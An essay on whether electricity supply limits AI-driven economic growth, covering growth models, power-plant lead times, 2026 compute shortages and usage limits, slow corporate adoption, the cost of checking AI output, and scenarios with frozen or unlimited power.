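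Because such prices would attract a great deal of investment, some people have taken electricity's small share of AI's costs as a reason to dismiss it as a limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formula seems at first to support them. At 10 cents per kWh, the world's electricity is worth about $3 trillion, or 3 percent of world output. An input with a weight that small would barely slow growth in their model even if its supply never increased, because a fixed input would need a weight of at least 32 percent to stop growth from accelerating.

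The formula assumes, however, that other inputs can partly replace the scarce one. A data center that has run out of electricity can't make up for it with more chips of the same kind, more buildings or more managers. Once the supply is fixed, electricity's share of costs is a poor guide to how much output depends on it. The limit is better judged by how many digital workers each kilowatt-hour supports and how soon the supply can grow.

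A high price can also move existing electricity to AI, but only up to a point. The first step in the worked example needs 9,000 TWh, more than the United States and the European Union generate together. The rest of the economy produces about $3.50 of output for every kWh the world generates, close to the $4 per kWh from a digital worker that uses 5 MWh. Diverting power from aluminum smelters may be worthwhile, but diverting it from the average user would gain little, and governments would probably intervene long before that. If a digital worker used only 0.5 MWh, diverting power would look far more worthwhile, but AI would also need much less of it.

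### AI and robots that build power plants

One reply to the power limit is that AI able to do most work could help build power plants, which could then run more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument for capital in general. China's economy has grown about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. Explosive growth requires about 30 percent a year, twice China's best rate, which they don't find far-fetched if AI helps to expand the capital stock.

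A simple calculation shows what the loop depends on. Suppose a gigawatt of AI capacity earns $20 billion a year and a new one costs $30 billion, including chips. If owners reinvest all their revenue and each new site opens T years after they pay for it, capacity eventually grows at a steady rate g that satisfies

g = (20 / 30) × e^(−g × T)

| Years from payment to opening | Growth a year, all revenue reinvested | Growth a year, half reinvested |
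|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 40% |
| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 28% | 18% |

More investment can't make up for a long lead time. If new power takes four years to arrive, even owners who reinvest every dollar fall just short of 30 percent growth. This calculation also overstates growth by ignoring worn-out chips and assuming that revenue per gigawatt never falls. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, but they assumed that part of each investment takes effect immediately, whereas a power plant produces nothing until it is finished.

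AI would therefore help power construction mainly by shortening the wait. Part of that wait is desk work, such as the studies grid operators do before connecting a new plant. AI could speed up much of this work without robots, but regulators and local voters would still take time to decide.

Other delays are physical, such as the three-to-four-year wait for turbines and transformers. Factories to make more of them take years to build, and each needs machines that other factories make. Robots could eventually ease the shortage of workers for power plants and the grid, but somebody has to manufacture them first. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000 and leave it out of their cost of a digital worker because they can't tell how far the price will fall.

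The loop would thus start slowly, with AI doing paperwork and design, and speed up if robots learned to do construction and factory work. Growth in electricity supply would depend on the physical tasks that AI learns last. An AI system that could do every office job but no manual work would need an enormous amount of electricity but could do only a limited amount to increase the supply.

### Materials, land and heat

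Generating 9,000 TWh a year from solar power would take about 7,000 GW of panels, 22 times what China installed in its record year. At roughly two hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 140,000 square kilometers, about 0.14 percent of the Earth's habitable land, so land isn't the obstacle. Materials are harder to judge. Panels, batteries and power lines need copper, aluminum and glass, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. Erdil and Besiroglu name land, energy and capital as the most likely bottlenecks but don't estimate materials. *GATE* lists raw material scarcity among the limits that a model with faster technological progress would probably need to include.

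Waste heat becomes a limit only much later. If AI used all the energy that GATE's ceiling on waste heat allows, there could be 2.8 trillion digital workers at 5 MWh each, more than 700 for every person in the workforce. Solar power would warm the planet less than this implies, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

### A lower ceiling or a later start

An energy limit would cap the size of the economy but still leave room for a long period of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people use now, and that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do. Under the tighter limit, land, output could still rise 100-fold with no gain in efficiency. That would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth a year.

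They use history to estimate the risk that some such input blocks explosive growth. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the rate at which populations can grow. A standard rule for estimating the probability of rare events then gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold more. They lower this estimate because capital and digital workers together seem well above the level needed for acceleration, and they judge it "unlikely" that land, energy or capital will prevent explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls their review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with a limited method.

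Their figures for sunlight and land measure how much is available, whereas the shortage of the late 2020s depends on how quickly companies can use it to generate electricity. A cap on power in those years would delay a large AI workforce, and the length of the delay would depend mostly on efficiency. The next table starts from the worked example for the end of 2025, in which 30 GW at 20 kWh per workday-equivalent gives AI the yearly output of 21 million full-time workers. It shows how long AI would take to match the output of 1.8 billion workers, if it could do the work, in one case where power keeps growing 1.9-fold a year and another where that growth stops at 100 GW.

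| Efficiency gain a year | Years with no power limit | Years with a 100 GW cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× (Google's cut in unit costs) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 years |
| 2.4× (recent gain in agent work per gigawatt) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 years |
| 1.4× (chip efficiency only) | 4.5 | 9.6 | 5.1 years |

If efficiency keeps improving as fast as it has lately, a power cap at three times the 2025 level causes a delay of less than a year. If efficiency improves only as fast as chips do, the delay is five years. Slow replacement of old chips would lengthen the delay somewhat in every case.

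A delay of this kind could postpone the boom without slowing it. Slow growth in electricity supply could also spread the same gain over more years, and then growth might never reach 30 percent a year. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, a digital worker needs 0.5 MWh a year, and AI gets the world's entire annual increase in electricity supply, about 1,000 TWh. Powering the 16.2 billion digital workers who would raise effective labor 2.13-fold would take eight years. Effective labor would grow about 10 percent a year over that period, which is very fast by historical standards but a third of the rate that counts as explosive. If each worker needed 5 MWh, powering even the first 1.8 billion would take nine years, and effective labor would grow about 3.5 percent a year.

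## Why the economy lags behind the best AI models

A model that can do a job makes the economy richer only after three delays. The supply lag is the time it takes to get enough copies of the model running. The adoption lag is the time companies take to start using the available copies. The output lag is the time between using AI and producing measurably more.

Electricity directly affects only the supply lag. More power lets a data center run more copies of a model, but hospitals would still have to rewrite their procedures, and clinical trials would take just as long. A shortage of electricity also slows adoption indirectly, because few companies will reorganize their work around a service that often lacks capacity.

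The supply lag alone could explain much of the gap so far. At the end of 2025, AI power capacity could support perhaps 14 to 58 million digital workers. If each workday-equivalent they produced had been worth $240, the median American's daily pay, they would have produced $1.2 trillion to $5 trillion a year, or about 1 to 5 percent of world output. This is a generous upper bound, since much of what people ask AI to do is worth far less.

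The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, about its average rate since the 1940s. A small AI effect would be easy to miss in that figure, so it doesn't show whether companies are slow to use AI or whether there is still too little AI labor to matter.

### What each explanation predicts

If a shortage of power or chips is limiting AI deployment, customers want more than providers can run. We would then expect prices for the best models to rise, providers to limit use, new customers to wait, and data centers to be full. If slow adoption is the limit, providers have more capacity than customers want, so we would expect idle chips and falling prices.

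Prices are the weakest of these tests. The cost of running a model falls so quickly that its price can drop even during a shortage. Many customers also pay a flat monthly fee, so providers can ration by tightening usage limits. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the usage included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at the prices developers pay per token. When the gap is 70-fold, the usage limit matters much more than the fee.

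### Limits and prices in 2026

Anthropic's annualized sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and The Information reported that its service became less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. In late March, Anthropic tightened its usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. In April, GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, paused new sign-ups for its Copilot coding assistant, according to LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026).

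Anthropic also stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, on their flat-rate plans. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, called capacity "a resource we manage thoughtfully" (Tangermann 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). When Anthropic rented computing capacity from SpaceX, it said it could raise the limits for some subscribers (Parekh, *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*). The limits loosened when capacity arrived, which is the best sign that the shortage was real.

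Other companies besides Anthropic were short of computing too. In July, Microsoft executives said the company was so short that it served its own Copilot before its cloud customers (Stanciuc 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). In late August, OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap it had removed earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of users' complaints. A month later, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted OpenAI's new prices as another sign of scarcity.

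Some limits on AI use come from cost. Elon Musk said xAI had throttled its Grok Bot because usage costs were "unsustainably high", according to TechRadar. A provider that loses money on its heaviest users will restrict them even if it has chips to spare.

Prices for the best models rose for most of this period. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025, about $30 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and about $50 for GPT-6 Astra by November. Customers were paying more for better models, while models as good as the old ones got cheaper. Epoch AI predicted this split in May 2026, expecting a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users toward smaller ones.

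But most recently, in November, Anthropic cut the price of its best models by 20 percent, from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The cut could mean that the shortage is easing, competition is getting tougher, or the new models cost less to run. Anthropic says the new models write up to 30 percent faster.

There is little sign of idle capacity. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, took in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48 percent from a year earlier (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, which could reflect late construction or caution. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that slow for Anthropic and attributes it mainly to stronger rival models,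 which means its customers had alternatives.

These signs point to a shortage of computing in 2026, but they don't show that electricity caused it. Providers have to order capacity before they know how much customers will want. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* pointed out that a company that overbuilds has spent huge sums on capacity nobody uses. Cautious orders followed by a surge in demand would produce the same limits even with plenty of power. Power matters for capacity already on order. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and when it would have electricity.

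### Slow adoption by companies

The best-known rival explanation is that people, companies and institutions change slowly, however fast the models improve. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will therefore take decades to spread. It cites a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, and AI agents hardly existed when they were collected.

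*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, describes how slowly factories adopted electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in American factories, and the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Productivity rose when each machine got its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the flow of work. That required new buildings, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

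People who expect faster adoption reply that an AI agent can use the software a company already has, so the company doesn't have to rebuild anything. OpenAI's own staff are the best example. Codex, its coding agent, accounted for less than 10 percent of the average employee's tokens in August 2025 and more than 85 percent by June 2026. According to OpenAI, engineers had made it their main tool by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April. At other organizations, the number of Codex users who aren't developers rose 189-fold in about ten months, though from a small base.

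The example of an AI company whose employees use its tools freely shows that habits can change in months when access is easy, but such a company is a poor model for a hospital or a bank. Most employers also have to settle who is responsible for mistakes, which data an agent may see and whether a regulator will object.

Computing can be scarce even while adoption is slow, because a few heavy users can take up most of the supply. The top 1 percent of Codex users at OpenAI run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two and a half agents working around the clock. Epoch estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. That would be enough for only 13 to 68 million people working like OpenAI's heaviest users, or 1 to 7 percent of the world's knowledge workers. The comparison is rough, since agents spend part of their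 time waiting for tests to finish.

Adoption can make the lag in electricity supply worse. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs expects always-on agents to need 60 to 130 times as much energy as the AI tools most people use today. A bank whose staff move from chatting with a model to running agents all day needs far more capacity, even with no new users.

### From use to output

A company can use AI heavily and still produce little more, because people have to check its work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into an open-source project, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 percent, the highest result Franzen lists. An attempt costs about $7 at one of the model's cheaper settings. If half the attempts fail and a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt, whether or not it succeeds, an accepted piece of code costs about $14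 in AI and $30 in checking. Halving the price of AI would lower the total by only 16 percent.

Errors also add up over long jobs. If an agent gets each hour of work right 95 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes an eight-hour job without an error 66 percent of the time and a 40-hour job only 13 percent of the time. Many managers prefer to keep giving agents short tasks, which saves less time.

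More electricity can make a model somewhat more reliable by letting it reason longer or try again, but this doesn't always work. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task on the same test and scored lower than a cheaper setting. Better models improve reliability more consistently, so reliability depends mostly on advances in the most capable models.

The steps AI doesn't speed up can also limit how much faster work gets done. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to reading, analysis and writing, and half to laboratory experiments. If AI makes the reading, analysis and writing ten times as fast, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an unlimited supply of instant AI labor would only double the project's speed.

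The best evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent substantial time checking what AI produced. The scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

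In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), nearly half of the scientists said their backlog was growing. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) identifies the laboratory as the place where AI helps least. Researchers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) face the same problem because their agents can propose ideas faster than anyone can test them.

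Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the scientific messages sent by 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised. Of those who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study comes from a company that sells AI, which makes its evidence of bottlenecks more convincing than its evidence of gains.

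Research is an extreme case, because a discovery made this year may not lead to a product for a decade. A call center has fewer steps after the AI's work is finished, so its gains should appear much sooner.

### Rationing the best models

When there isn't enough power to run the best model for everyone, providers can reserve that model for the most valuable work and give other customers an older or smaller one. This greatly reduces the economic cost of the shortage.

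Suppose customers send 30 million requests a day. If the best model answers them all, 10 million are worth $100 each, 10 million are worth $20 each and 10 million are worth $5 each, for a total of $1.25 billion. The provider has enough power to run the best model for only half of the requests. It also has a cheaper model that uses a sixth of the power and delivers 90 percent of the value. Both ratios come from a claim about capability and price in Martindale (2026), *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*.

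| How the provider uses its power | Value per day | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Best model only, first come, first served | $625 million | 50% |
| Best model only, most valuable requests first | $1,100 million | 88% |
| Best model for the top 12 million, cheaper model for the rest | $1,229 million | 98% |
| The same, if the cheaper model delivers half the value | $1,145 million | 92% |

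The result holds only if the cheaper, older model can do the work. When only the best model can do a job, the full value of every request the provider turns away in a shortage is lost.

Providers already sort customers this way. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Fable, for most coding and office work, and suggests that a cheaper model can consult Fable when it gets stuck. Customers can pay double for Fable to write up to 2.5 times as fast. Companies also ration their own use. Morales reported in June that rising costs were pushing firms toward Chinese and open-source models.

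Some restrictions on access to AI models don't come from scarcity, and more electricity wouldn't lift them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards, only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google first gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cybersecurity defenders.

Rationing protects output, but it widens the gap between what the best models can do and what most people use. It also favors whoever can pay, so a trading firm may get the best model before a public hospital does, even though the hospital's work matters more.

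### If AI power stopped growing today

AI power capacity is probably about 55 GW now, if it has kept growing 1.9-fold a year since the end of 2025. Suppose it stayed at that level for five years, but companies could still replace chips and move capacity between sites.

The best AI models would keep improving at first. EPRI's projections imply that training would draw 11 to 44 GW on average in 2030. Developers could find 11 GW, a fifth of the frozen total, by diverting power from serving customers, but 44 GW would leave too little for the services whose revenue pays for training. Once developers could give training no more power, the computation used in the largest runs would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year instead of the recent fourfold. Growth that recently took one year would then take four. Most of the progress would have to come from better algorithms.

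This would affect the AI workforce immediately. A supply of 55 GW supports about 26 million digital workers if 40 percent of the power goes to inference and a workday-equivalent takes 20 kWh. The last column of the table assumes that power instead grows 1.9-fold a year through 2029 and 30 percent a year after that, reaching about 640 GW.

| Efficiency gain a year | Digital workers at the end of 2031, power frozen | Digital workers at the end of 2031, power growing |
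|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (chip efficiency only) | 140 million | 1.6 billion |
| 2.4× (recent gain in agent work per gigawatt) | 2.1 billion | 24 billion |

With the slower efficiency gain, the frozen AI workforce would equal about 4 percent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. Companies would keep bidding for it, providers would keep rationing it, and most employers would have little reason to redesign jobs around it. Even if AI became far better than today's models, its effect on world output could still be modest.

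With the faster gain, there would be two digital workers for every knowledge worker by 2031, even without new power. The freeze would have delayed that workforce by about two years. But these agents would be about as capable as today's, and much better ones would each need more power. By then, adoption and checking would probably matter more than electricity for office work that today's models can do.

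### If AI had unlimited power from tomorrow

Unlimited power would help less than a freeze in the power supply would hurt, because chips would soon become the limit. At the end of 2025, 60 to 80 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold was running. If that is still true, switching on the rest would give a one-time increase in capacity of 25 to 67 percent. The gain from unlimited power would be smaller, since some of the idle chips were still in transit or waiting for technicians.

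After that, growth would depend on how fast factories can make chips and memory. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, since lenders have already put up about $35 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will use and $15.2 billion for the data centers to house them.

Unlimited electricity would matter most around 2028 and 2029, when forecasters expect the grid to be tightest. Avoiding a one-year delay across the industry would leave 40 to 100 percent more capacity running. Frontier models would arrive only months sooner, because developers already give their largest training runs priority. Most of that gain would come from opening multi-gigawatt campuses without waiting for turbines or a grid connection.

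With twice as much AI labor, usage limits would loosen, prices would fall faster, and programmers, who already use all the AI they can get, would do more with it. But hospitals would still have to change their procedures, and scientists would still have to run their experiments. Over five years, AI's contribution to output would be much less than twice as large, because the work that AI can't do would limit the gains.

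This scenario would also be the hardest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If companies adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, data centers with unlimited power would soon have chips that nobody wanted to rent. Gartner analyst Will Sommer estimates that AI companies need close to $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2029 to pay for what they are building, as Tangermann reports, or about 30 times Anthropic's current rate. Without that revenue, lenders would stop paying for new data centers, and the supply of AI labor would stop growing for lack of customers.
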